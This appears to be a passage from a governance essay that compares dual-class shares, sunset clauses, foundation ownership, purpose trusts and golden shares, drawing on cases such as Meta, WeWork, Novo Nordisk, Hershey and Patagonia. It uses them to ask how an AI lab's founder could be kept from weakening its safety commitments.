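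Their remedy is a sunset clause, which would end the extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder voted to extend them. In *The Problem of Sunsets*, Fisch and Solomon (2019) object that any fixed period is arbitrary. Workday, a software company, chose twenty years when its founders were 71 and 46. Even five years is too long if a founder's plans are bad from the start, while a founder with good plans may lose control when she is still the best person to have it. Fisch and Solomon also doubt that large institutional investors have the right incentives to vote for a worthwhile extension. Kim and Michaely, who favour time limits, concede that a founder may behave worse as the deadline approaches.

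Adams and Ferreira discuss a different reply, based on economic theory. Dual-class shares might make it easier to replace a poor leader, because a better one can gain control by buying a small block of shares instead of half the company. The founder knows more than the buyer about what the company is worth, and the fewer shares change hands, the less she can use that knowledge to hold out for a high price. This works if the founder cares mainly about money. It is unlikely to dislodge a founder who wants control for its own sake, or who sincerely believes she must stay in charge for the good of humanity.

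Fisch and Solomon would rather tie a sunset to an event that makes founder control less useful, such as the founder dying, becoming incapacitated, leaving or transferring her shares. An ownership-based clause ends the extra votes when the insiders' stake falls below a set level. Kim and Michaely checked which sunset clauses 373 companies had adopted when they listed between 1994 and 2015, and what resulted from those clauses. Some companies had more than one clause.

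| What ends the extra votes | Companies with the clause | How often it had taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period after the IPO | About 24 | 9 of the 17 companies whose date had passed |
| Transfer of high-vote shares to outsiders | 212 | 8 of the 224 companies with a transfer clause, an ownership clause or both |
| Insiders' stake falls below a threshold | 86 | Included in the row above |

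When a company still had unequal votes as its time limit arrived, the limit almost always ended them. Of the other eight companies, three had already moved to equal votes for different reasons, and five had been bought or had left the stock market. The transfer and ownership clauses hardly ever took effect, because a founder who wants to keep her votes can avoid selling too many shares. Fisch and Solomon, using an investor group's records, knew of only three companies where a time limit had ended dual-class voting, but both counts are small.

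None of these clauses responds to a change in the founder's aims. A founder whose values have drifted may still be healthy, in her job and holding all her shares. A time limit would eventually end her control, but it would transfer power to ordinary shareholders, who may care even less about safety than she does. In principle, a company could write a clause that ended the extra votes if the founder abandoned the mission, but somebody would have to decide whether she had, and that person would need protection from her votes.

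### Meta's outvoted shareholders

Meta, Facebook's parent company, is a good test of what happens when outside shareholders object and the founder doesn't need their money. Minette (2026), who works on shareholder advocacy at Mercy Investment Services, reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns 14% of the company and has nearly 60% of the votes. The formula gives 62% of the votes for a 14% stake.

Meta shareholders have repeatedly proposed moving to one vote per share. Fortune (2015) reported the defeat of one such proposal. Another received 26.5% of the vote in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. If Zuckerberg voted against it with 60% of the votes, it must have won about two-thirds of the rest, and more if some outsiders didn't vote. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a statement by the proposal's supporters published by PRI, puts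 outside support in 2025 at 88%, but the proposal would have failed even with 100%.

Most outside shareholders wanted more power over Meta, but they might not use it to impose stricter standards. *Meta AGM Results* lists the other proposals from the 2026 meeting. One on oversight of how Meta uses data for AI received 10.2% of the vote, and one on child safety and executives' pay received 3.4%. On the same assumptions, about a quarter of outside votes supported the first and fewer than a tenth supported the second, so both would have lost even without Zuckerberg's votes.

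Zuckerberg did give way once. He had promised to donate nearly all his Facebook shares during his lifetime, which would eventually have cost him his majority of the votes. In April 2016 Facebook proposed to give every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they held. If Zuckerberg had sold or given away all his non-voting shares, he would have kept every vote with a third of his former stake. The smallest stake that could control the company would have fallen from 9.1% to about 3%. In a statement quoted by Kim and Michaely, Facebook said the new shares would help it maintain its "long-term focus".

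Within days of the proposal, investors sued in Delaware, arguing that the directors had approved a deal that benefited Zuckerberg at other shareholders' expense. His own votes were still enough to pass the plan at that year's shareholder meeting. In September 2017, days before a trial where he was due to testify, Facebook dropped the plan. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his giving and still keep control for at least twenty years.

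The lawsuit probably stopped the plan, since the plan had already survived a vote and plenty of criticism. But there was no trial, so no judge decided whether the directors had breached their duties. The investors stopped Zuckerberg from extending his control but did not reduce the control he already had. They also lost the plan's provision that would have converted his ten-vote shares into ordinary ones if he stopped leading the company.

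### Uber and WeWork: founders who needed money

Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 despite his strong voting rights. Uber's early shares carried ten votes each, and Kalanick could also fill three seats on the board. After months of scandal over sexual harassment at the company and its use of software to evade regulators, five large investors sent him a letter demanding that he leave. Mike Isaac reported in the *New York Times* that they together held about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to remove him.

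The investors could still withdraw their support in public. Uber had billions of dollars in the bank, but it was losing hundreds of millions every quarter and would need investors' confidence to raise more or to list its shares. Kalanick resigned within hours but kept his votes and his seat on the board. The board, including Kalanick, later agreed to end the extra votes and move to one vote per share if the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought a large stake. The purchase went through in January 2018.

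Adam Neumann of WeWork, which rented out office space, had more formal power. When the company published its IPO plans in August 2019, his shares carried twenty votes each, and he could have dismissed the entire board. WeWork had lost about $900 million in six months and was counting on the IPO for cash. Investors objected to the losses, Neumann's business dealings with the company and his control over it. He cut his votes to ten a share, but investors still weren't satisfied, and WeWork postponed the IPO. SoftBank, its largest outside investor, joined some of the directors in pressing him to resign. On 24 September he stepped down as chief executive and accepted three votes a share, which ended his majority of the votes.

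Neumann could have used his votes to replace the directors who wanted him out, but the company was about to run out of cash and he could not force anyone to invest. His votes did improve his bargaining position. The rescue that SoftBank agreed to in October included an offer to buy nearly $1 billion of his shares.

In both cases, the founder left because the company needed money or support from people who would no longer give it while he was in charge. The study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman is consistent with this. Adams and Ferreira report that whether a chief executive was replaced had no detectable relation to his or her own voting power, but was related to the voting power of the venture capitalists.

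Funders can therefore constrain a founder who holds a majority of votes, but only while the company needs money and has few other places to get it. Meta pays for its projects out of profits, so its investors can't make a comparable threat. An AI lab that spends far more than it earns is closer to WeWork's position, whatever voting rights its founders have under its charter. If the lab becomes profitable, its founders will be harder to remove just as their products become more powerful.

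Funders also act for their own reasons. Uber's investors backed Kalanick's aggressive methods for years and turned on him when those methods began to threaten the value of their shares. An AI company's investors might also turn on a founder whose recklessness had led to lawsuits or a public disaster. They would have much less reason to object if she quietly weakened a safety test and released a profitable model. If she stopped training because the model failed the test, they could threaten to withhold the next round of funding until she resumed, and her 60% of the votes would not help her refuse.

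## Companies owned by foundations

The founder of the invented lab could give her shares, which carry 60% of the votes, to an industrial foundation, a foundation that holds a controlling stake in a business. She could then no longer sack the board or regain control by buying the shares back. Founders in northern Europe have made such gifts for more than a century, usually late in life. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, report that industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Some founders had no suitable heirs, and many wanted their companies to outlive them. Tax was also a motive, since until 1987 Danish law exempted these gifts from inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes.

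### How a founder gives a company away

In Denmark, the founder signs a deed or writes a will that transfers the shares to the foundation and states its purpose. The deed of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, is typical. Under it, the foundation's first purpose is to continue and develop the company, and it also supports charitable causes out of the profits. Under Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, the official text of the Danish act on commercial foundations, the founder can never take the gift back, and the foundation's management must be independent of the founder. The act also treats major donors as founders, which makes it harder to get round the rules by having a friend supply the shares.

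The foundation has a board of at least three people. The founder usually picks the first members, and they choose their successors, although some deeds give seats to the founder's descendants or to an outside body. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. According to *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024* (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, 2024), founders and their relatives can sit on the board but cannot make up a majority of it. A founder can reserve the right to approve certain decisions, such as the sale of a particular asset, but cannot keep a veto over changes to the foundation's purpose.

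The foundation's board then votes the shares at shareholder meetings, and so chooses the company's directors. If the hypothetical founder had done all this before her views changed, she might still run the lab, but she could not replace directors who told her to stop training. She would have to persuade them, or persuade the foundation's board to replace them.

The Danish Business Authority, a public body, supervises the foundation. It checks the deed, can remove board members who break the law, and can appoint new ones. It must also approve any decision that might endanger the foundation's existence or conflict with its deed. Ørberg and colleagues explain that a foundation's intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue, so enforcement depends largely on this regulator. Hansmann and Thomsen call its supervision light. It can act when a board ignores the deed, but not when a board runs the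 business badly, and they knew of only one recent case in which it had replaced board members. The regulator could therefore act against a board that openly sold a lab's models as weapons in breach of its deed, but a board that accepted a weaker safety test year after year could say that it was using its judgement.

Changing the purpose itself requires the state's approval. The authorities used to grant it only if the old purpose had become impossible or clearly inappropriate to fulfil. Njord Law's *Erhvervsankenævnet underkender Civilstyrelsens praksis for vedtægtsændringer* describes a May 2018 ruling in which an appeals board relaxed this test, so that the purpose now only has to have become inappropriate and the change has to fit the founder's wishes. Ørberg and colleagues write that the right test is still in dispute and that most scholars prefer a strict one. Under either test, the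 foundation's board has to convince an official who has no stake in the company. In Delaware, by contrast, the invented founder could delete her stopping rule with her own votes and a board she chose.

### Bosch separates the money from the votes

A Danish foundation's board usually controls both the company's votes and the dividends on the foundation's shares. At Bosch, the German engineering company, votes and dividends belong to different bodies. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94% of the equity but has no votes. About 93% of the votes belong to a separate partnership, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, which has almost no equity. The founder's family holds most of the remaining equity and votes. The partners in the Industrietreuhand, who have included past and present Bosch executives, choose their own successors.

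Under this arrangement, a charity that is short of money cannot make the company pay a larger dividend or sell a division. The partners who vote gain almost nothing from higher profits, so they have little financial reason to abandon the founder's aims. But they also lose little if the company does badly, and the charity that would bear the loss cannot dismiss them. Some of the partners are executives, who know the business but help to supervise their own work or that of close colleagues. A lab that copied Bosch would also need to state the voting partners' purpose, since people with little interest in profit could also have little interest in safety.

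### Do these companies last longer?

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish companies owned by industrial foundations with about 50,000 others, using records from 2003 to 2012. It excludes financial companies and very small ones. The table shows some of the differences that remained after adjusting for size, profitability and industry.

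| Foundation-owned companies had | Compared with all others | Compared with family-owned ones |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 percentage points more | 6 points more |
| Managers leaving per year, after a profitable year | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Managers leaving per year, after a loss | 0.02 more | 0.07 more |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

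More equity means less debt, and so less danger that creditors will force a company to change course. Foundation-owned companies kept managers longer in good years, though the difference from family companies was only marginally significant. After a loss, at least as many managers left them as left other companies. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a foundation's board finds it easier to replace a manager than a family does to replace a relative, but the records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. The score for long-term behaviour, which combines measures of investment, employment and finance, hardly differed between foundation-owned and other companies.

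Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10% for other companies. But founders typically hand a company to a foundation when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had reached 30. By the age of 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. At a constant annual rate, that is a loss of about 5.2% of the remaining ordinary companies each year, and 1.2% of the foundation-owned ones.

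Even this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of foundation ownership. A company whose founder gave it to a foundation when it was 45 years old must have survived from age 30 to 45 under ordinary ownership. Thomsen and colleagues also count a company as gone if another one absorbs it, and foundations commonly refuse to sell. Some of the difference therefore shows only that foundations keep what they own. That matters to a founder worried about takeovers, but it doesn't prove that foundations manage companies better. In a correction, *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the research.

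Caution does not seem to reduce these companies' returns much. Earlier studies that Hansmann and Thomsen summarise found that they earned about the same returns as other Danish companies, with less variation from year to year. This is odd, because standard theory predicts waste when nobody can dismiss the people in charge. However, the comparison is flawed because foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the figures. Other research found that small foundation-owned companies did worse than their peers and large ones did better.

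The hardest problem is selection bias. A founder who gives a company to a foundation is likely to own a successful one, since few people want to leave a failing company as their legacy. She may also have run it cautiously for decades before the foundation existed. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that half of the companies they studied had been under foundation ownership for more than fifty years, long enough for any initial advantage to fade.

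Hansmann and Thomsen's own account of Danish savings banks points the other way. A 1988 law let these banks, which had been cooperatives, become ordinary companies controlled by new foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Banking is risky and 17 is a small sample, but these banks are the closest thing to a test of foundation ownership that no successful founder chose. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that directors work harder when they feel like a founder's heirs.

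### How far the foundation should be from the company

Some foundations are hardly separate from the companies they own. The same people sit on both boards, in the same building, and declare which body they are acting for. Other foundations have their own directors, staff and offices. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, an earlier version of their work, Hansmann and Thomsen called this separation "managerial distance". They argued that with enough of it, a foundation's directors see the company as an outside owner would.

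To measure it in the 2018 version, they studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and gave each one point for every feature it had from the following list:

- no more than two people sit on both boards
- the company has other, private shareholders
- some of its shares trade on the stock exchange
- the foundation controls more than one company
- the foundation has a different address
- its deed includes a general charitable purpose

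A company could score at most five, since it could not get points for both kinds of outside shareholder. The average score was 2.1. Return on assets was about 1.1 percentage points higher for each extra point, a large difference given that the average return was 5%.

Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, against 3.8% for those that shared more. Returns were highest where shared directors made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, in practice one or two people, and lower where there were none. Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation is that a foundation's board needs someone who knows what is going on inside the company, but loses its independence if most of its members helped make the decisions they are reviewing.

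Profitable companies might be better able to afford separate offices and outside directors. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen worked out the scores that 84 of the companies would have had in 1998. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict later scores, which supports their view that the separation came first. But when they compared each company only with itself over time, the effect was no longer significant. Scores barely changed over those years, so this test was not very informative, and they do not consider the question settled.

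Danish policy has moved toward less overlap between the boards of foundations and the companies they own. For years, the law required most directors of a savings bank's foundation to sit on the bank's board as well. Parliament repealed this rule in 2011, after the bank failures and after seeing Hansmann and Thomsen's early results. Official recommendations now discourage heavy overlap at other foundations. HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management* explains that a foundation can depart from the recommendations but has to declare it, and the regulator may ask why.

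All of this research measures success by profit or survival, which suits foundations whose deeds require them to keep a brewery or a paint company prosperous. The hypothetical lab's mission may require it not to release a profitable model, and directors who think like outside owners could want to release it even if they are independent of the founder. The finding about one or two shared directors applies better to the lab, because its overseers also need to know what the executives know without having approved it all beforehand.

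### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as those the public can buy. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a minority of its company, OpenAI, but appoints its directors. The Danish foundation's purpose is to provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and a sister company, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Its deed bars it from selling the shares with extra votes.

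By 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the American market for weight-loss drugs. In May it announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025) reports that the share price had fallen by more than 53%. The foundation then wanted to replace most of the board because it thought the directors had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing. The directors proposed bringing in some new members while keeping some existing ones for continuity.

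The foundation's votes made the outcome certain. On 21 October, the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would not stand for re-election. Shareholders met 24 days later and elected the foundation's candidates, including Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen already chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. Some outside investors, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, declined to support him. One objection was that the same man would lead both the company and the body meant to judge its board. On Hansmann and Thomsen's index, one shared director is no problem, but a shared chair counts no more than any other shared member.

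It is too early to say whether the change helped. In February 2026, Novo Nordisk forecast that sales would fall by 5–13% that year, and its shares dropped sharply, though the new board had been in place for less than three months. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) counted eight members of the executive team who had left or announced their departure since spring 2025. The latest was the finance director, who had been at the company for 27 years. Some of these changes began under the old board.

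Both sides could say they were serving the founders' purpose. The foundation thought a failing strategy threatened the company's stability, and the old directors thought removing most of the board at once did too. The deed does not settle which was right, so the foundation followed its own judgement about the business. The case is good evidence that a foundation can remove a board in weeks, but weaker evidence that it would do so to protect a mission at the expense of profit, because here the foundation wanted a recovery in sales, as most investors did.

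### Zeiss and a founder who wrote everything down

Ernst Abbe, a physicist who became a partner in Carl Zeiss's optical company, tried to leave less to judgement. He created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889, gave it his shares in the company and in the Schott glassworks, and in 1896 completed a long statute for it. The statute gave workers rights to paid holidays, pensions and compensation if they lost their jobs. No manager could earn more than ten times the average worker's income. The company had to appoint people without regard to their ancestry, religion or politics.

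Abbe had the state oversee the foundation, through the ministry responsible for the University of Jena. That protected the foundation from the managers and from his own heirs, but not from changes of government. The Nazis took control of the region's government, and Zeiss used forced labour during the Second World War. Abbe's rules about the dignity of workers were still formally in place, but the officials who should have enforced them served a regime that rejected them. In 1948, the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the works in Jena. Managers whom American troops had taken west rebuilt the company there, and the foundation moved its seat to West Germany.

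Abbe had made Zeiss and Schott part of the foundation, with no separate legal existence, so a disaster at one could have ruined the other. In 2004 the foundation turned them into separate companies with their own boards and became their only shareholder. Its new statute forbids it to sell the shares, but both groups have raised outside money through their subsidiaries, and Schott listed part of its pharmaceutical packaging business in 2023.

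The reform departed from Abbe's design, but it is hard to call it a betrayal. He wanted the businesses to last, treat their workers well and support science, but the legal form he chose put their survival at greater risk as they grew. The ban on selling suggests that the reformers distinguished his aims from his arrangements for achieving them. A lab's founders might do the same by making its purpose much harder to change than the rules for carrying it out. Someone would still have to decide which rules those are, and the invented founder would probably include her safety test among them.

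### The sale that Hershey's trustees had to abandon

The American chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a charitable trust in 1909 to run a school for orphan boys. In 1918, he gave it his shares in the Hershey company. The trust differs in legal form from a Danish foundation but works in much the same way. By 2002, it held about a third of the company's equity and more than three-quarters of its votes.

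More than half of the trust's money was in that one company, so if chocolate sales collapsed, the school's income would too. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises the state's charities, had itself encouraged the trustees to spread their investments. In July 2002, news broke that the trustees were looking for a buyer for the whole company. Employees, former pupils and residents of Hershey, the town the founder had built around his factory, protested that a new owner might close plants.

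The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block any sale, arguing that it could harm the community. On 4 September, a judge temporarily barred the trustees from proceeding. They kept considering bids, and the chewing gum company Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. On 17 September, the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. Most of them left the board over the following months. Pennsylvania then passed a law that requires trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before they give up control of a company, so that a court can review the decision.

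Milton Hershey's deed set up the trust to support the school and did not require the trustees to keep the company. Selling at a high price was a reasonable way to protect the school's income. But Hershey had also spent his life building the town, and opponents of the sale were probably right that he would have hated it. The trustees followed the deed, while the attorney general defended a broader view of what Hershey had wanted, which was also popular with voters. A founder who cares about something beyond the stated purpose should therefore put it in the deed, so that later officials don't have to guess.

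The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick estimated from movements in the share price that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders $2.7 billion. They took this as evidence that control by a charitable trust is inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was one event at one company. They also point out that Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the wider market over the four years around the blocked sale. Both findings could be true, since a well-run company can still be worth more to a buyer.

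In this case, a public official also overruled a foundation's overseers within weeks, which the Danish regulator very rarely does. Fisher could do it because selling the company was a single visible act that he could ask a court to forbid. A gradual loosening of safety tests would have given him no single act to challenge.

### Why American foundations rarely own companies

Industrial foundations used to be common in the United States. In the 1960s, members of Congress and Treasury officials worried that rich families were using them to avoid tax while keeping control of their businesses, and that foundation managers paid more attention to the businesses than to charity. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 made such ownership very expensive. A private foundation (roughly, a charity funded by one or a few sources) can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, including shares held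 by its major donors, their families and its managers. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company.

A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. After that it owes a tax of 10% of the excess each year, and eventually 200% if it still does not sell. For an excess worth $10 billion, the tax would be $1 billion a year and then $20 billion. The Hershey trust avoided this tax because tax law does not treat it as a private foundation, since it supports a school.

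If the hypothetical founder gave her 60% of the votes to a private foundation, the foundation would have to sell most of them, probably to the investors she wanted to keep out. Thomsen and colleagues argue that governments should remove such barriers and let founders choose. But the fear behind the 1969 law had some basis. Hansmann and Thomsen note that owners elsewhere, most notably in the Netherlands, have used foundations to entrench managers or avoid tax.

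Congress made an exception in 2018 for companies like Newman's Own. The actor Paul Newman had left this food business to his foundation, which was approaching a deadline to sell it. Under the exception, a private foundation can keep a company if it owns all the voting shares and did not buy them. The company must give its profits to charity, apart from a reasonable reserve, and must run independently of the donor's family. Major donors and their relatives cannot work for the company or sit on its board, and most of the foundation's directors must come from outside the company's management and the donor's family.

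These conditions would do a good deal to separate an AI lab's founder from its overseer, but few labs could accept them. A founder who had given the foundation its shares could not run the lab, and outside investors could have neither votes nor a share of the profits. Newman's Own can pay for next year's salad dressing out of this year's sales, but an AI lab may need billions of dollars for computing power before it has earned that much.

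## Purpose trusts and shares with a veto

The tax limits that keep most American foundations from owning companies apply to private foundations, which are a type of charity. A founder can avoid these limits by giving her voting shares to a purpose trust that is not a charity. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. So is the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The founder of a purpose trust has to decide who will make sure the trustees follow its purpose.

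### Why trusts normally need beneficiaries

Suppose the founder of the invented lab put her 60% of the votes into a trust "for the safe development of AI", and the trustees then helped to weaken her safety test. In a family trust, the children meant to benefit could sue, but this trust would have no such beneficiaries. Gary (2025), in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, explains that courts traditionally refused to enforce such trusts and often declared them void. Judges also worried that they couldn't tell whether trustees were following a vague purpose, and that the trust might tie up property forever.

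Charitable trusts are an exception that English law first recognised in 1601. In most American states, the attorney general enforces them on the public's behalf. But a kind purpose can fail to qualify legally as charitable. Gary, a law professor who helped draft Oregon's law on purpose trusts, gives the example of money for schoolchildren to buy sweets on the last day of term.

Courts sometimes let a willing trustee carry out a non-charitable purpose, such as tending a grave or looking after a dog. Lawyers called this an honorary trust. Nobody could force the trustee to follow the instructions, but if he didn't, the property went back to the founder's estate.

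State legislatures later made these trusts enforceable. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, lets the founder or a court appoint someone to enforce the purpose. It also suggests a limit of 21 years and lets a court remove any money the purpose doesn't require. Under a version of this rule that covers trusts for animals, a court cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million. A lab's founder would not want a judge to decide that her trust needs fewer shares to protect the mission, or want the trust to expire just as her company becomes powerful.

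### What Delaware and Oregon allow

Delaware dropped both limits from its own statute, section 3556 of title 12. A trust there can have any purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", and it can last indefinitely. In 2025 the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* filled in some details about enforcement. Oregon went further in 2019 and created the stewardship trust, a special form for owning businesses. The table compares the default rules, which the founder can change where the law allows.

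| | Delaware purpose trust | Oregon stewardship trust |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No limit | No limit, if the trust's terms provide for this |
| Who enforces it | An enforcer, whom the trust's terms or a court appoints | One or more enforcers, with the rights of a beneficiary |
| If there is no enforcer | A court can appoint one | A court must appoint one |
| Who directs the votes | Whoever the terms specify | A committee of at least three people |
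| Who can rewrite it | The founder, the trustees, any other fiduciaries and the enforcers, all together | All committee members and all enforcers together |

An enforcer makes the trustees follow the trust's purpose, by suing them if necessary. Some trusts also have a trust protector, who has specific powers over the trustees, such as dismissing them or approving changes to the terms. *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), by the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, explains that enforcers and protectors both owe fiduciary duties unless the trust's terms release them. The terms can also give the enforcer, or someone else, the exclusive right to sue. This prevents other people from harassing the trustees with lawsuits, but it also means that nobody will sue if the founder gives that right to a friend who never uses it.

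If nobody enforces a Delaware trust, the trustees still have the same duties, but they can neglect them without consequence. A court won't check on them unprompted. Only someone with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" can ask it to appoint an enforcer or remove a bad one. A person who fears that a lab's next model will endanger everybody would probably fail that test, because everybody shares their interest in preventing the danger.

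In July 2026 Delaware made it easier to fill vacant posts in trusts. But according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), the new power belongs to a trust's beneficiaries, and a purpose trust usually has none. No one has to fill a vacancy unless the trust's terms or another law require it. So a founder who wants enforcement to continue after the first enforcer dies needs to write down how to choose the next one.

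The founder should also check who can rewrite the trust. Under the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), even an irrevocable trust can be changed, including in ways that go against its central purpose, if its founder and every fiduciary agree in writing or state that they don't object. This resembles Parfit's story, in which the husband could revoke his gift only with his wife's consent. The trustees and enforcers have no duty to agree, and the law protects them if they refuse, but a founder whose values have drifted may have chosen all of them. She can prevent this at the start by forbidding such changes in the trust's terms, though that would also make honest mistakes harder to fix.

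In Oregon, the trustee, the enforcers and the committee must all be different people. According to the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust*, the committee votes the shares and reports to the trustee and enforcers at least once a year. The trustee must obey the committee unless an order plainly contradicts the trust's terms or the trustee knows it would be a serious breach of duty.

Suppose such a committee controlled the invented lab and decided to drop the safety test. An enforcer could sue, but the committee could dismiss her first, with or without a reason. It could choose her successor only if the terms allowed it, and if the post was empty, a court would have to fill it. Dismissing her would still gain the committee time, which might be enough to release a model. A founder could prevent this by letting only a court dismiss an enforcer.

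Oregon's law grew out of the experience of Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor whose founders wanted to retire without selling to a buyer who might abandon organic farming. In 2018 they used a Delaware trust instead. The trust's protector committee represents employees, farmers, customers, investors and community groups. To vote for the committee, employees must have worked at the company for three years and pass a written test on its purposes and governance.

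The company first borrowed enough to buy half the voting shares, which gave the trust control. It raised more money by selling non-voting shares with a basic dividend of 5% a year. Investors who cared about organic food accepted those terms. An AI lab could also sell non-voting shares, but investors who put in billions would probably expect a much higher return and more say.

### The golden share

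Some steward-owned companies keep their voting shares out of a trust and give an outsider a veto over a few decisions. People close to the business control a steward-owned company but cannot sell that control for profit. Gary describes the usual split into three classes of shares.

| Class | Share of votes | Right to profits | Usual holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward shares | 99% | None | People active in the business |
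| Non-voting shares | None | Dividends | Founders, their families, investors or a charity |
| One golden share | 1% | Little or none | An outside foundation |

The golden share carries only 1% of the votes, but its holder can block a sale of the company or any change that would reunite votes with profits. Stewards must pass their shares to successors who meet the company's criteria, and cannot sell them or leave them to their children. The Purpose Foundation, which promotes this model, holds the golden share in several companies, including Ecosia, a search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects.

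If the invented founder held all the steward shares, she would have 99% of the votes instead of 60%. The veto would stop her from selling the lab, and she would no longer gain from a higher share price, so money would give her less reason to drift. But if she came to believe the safety test was too cautious, the veto would not stop her from weakening it. She could extend the veto to cover the test, but the foundation would then need enough technical knowledge to judge her changes and a way to find out about any she didn't announce.

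Most golden shares of this kind are no more than about ten years old, and Oregon's stewardship trusts are newer. There is no well-known case of a founder who adopted either one, changed her mind and tried to bypass it.

### Patagonia's founder gives up the shares

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, was furious when *Forbes* put him on its list of billionaires in 2017. He wanted to get rid of his fortune, but he had once told a director that the company would have to close when he died because he didn't trust anyone else to run it. *How Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard decided to give away his billions* (Gelles, 2025) describes more than two years of meetings about what to do. A financial adviser, Dan Mosley, eventually suggested a purpose trust, which people had mostly used for pets, cemetery plots and other small matters.

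In September 2022, the family that owned Patagonia gave away all its shares, which were worth about $3 billion. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) announced that the Patagonia Purpose Trust would own all the voting shares, 2% of the total. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit that receives the profits the company doesn't reinvest and can campaign politically. Holdfast is not a private foundation, so the 20% limit on how much of a business such foundations can own doesn't apply to it.

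The trust can replace Patagonia's directors and block changes to the company's charter, including any attempt to drop its promise to give 1% of sales to environmental groups. Holdfast has no votes, so it can compel much less. Patagonia expected to pay it roughly $100 million a year, depending on how the business did. According to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*, Holdfast had received $180 million by late 2025, or somewhat less than $60 million a year. The directors decide how much to reinvest, and Holdfast can ask them to pay it more but cannot replace them.

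The Chouinards no longer own Patagonia, but they still have a great deal of power over it. Patagonia states that the family elects and oversees the trust's leadership, and that family members sit on the company's board. The family also guides Holdfast's work. Fortune (2022) argued that the family had really given away only the profits.

Gelles calls the structure an "ironclad guarantee" that Patagonia will endure and keep funding nature after its founder has gone. It is too new for anyone to know whether that is true. In November 2025, Chouinard was 87, still working and still worried about the planet (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard says he’s ‘working harder than an 87-year-old should’*). His aims do not seem to have changed, so nobody has had to restrain him. The arrangement protects the company against outside buyers and heirs who want to cash in. But if the family's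 idea of the mission changed, the people best placed to object would be people the family had chosen.

### John Lewis considers an outside investor

The John Lewis Partnership, which runs British department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets, is a much older example. John Spedan Lewis, the founder's son, began transferring the business to a trust in 1929 and completed the transfer in 1950. The trust holds the company for the benefit of its employees, called partners, so it is not a pure purpose trust. They share in the profits through a bonus but have no shares of their own to sell. They also elect most of a council that can dismiss the chair.

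In 1999, some partners called for a stock-market listing that might have given each of them a windfall. The chairman, Stuart Hampson, refused, and the campaign failed. A more serious challenge came from a later chair, Sharon White. In March 2023, the partnership reported an annual loss of £234 million and cancelled the bonus. The *Sunday Times* then reported that White was considering selling a minority stake to raise £1–2 billion.

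White could explore the idea but could not carry it out alone, because changing the partnership's constitution required the council's agreement. In May the council backed her to continue leading the business but voted no confidence in her performance over the previous year. The no-confidence vote did not oblige her to resign. The partnership later dropped the idea of outside investment, and White left in 2024.

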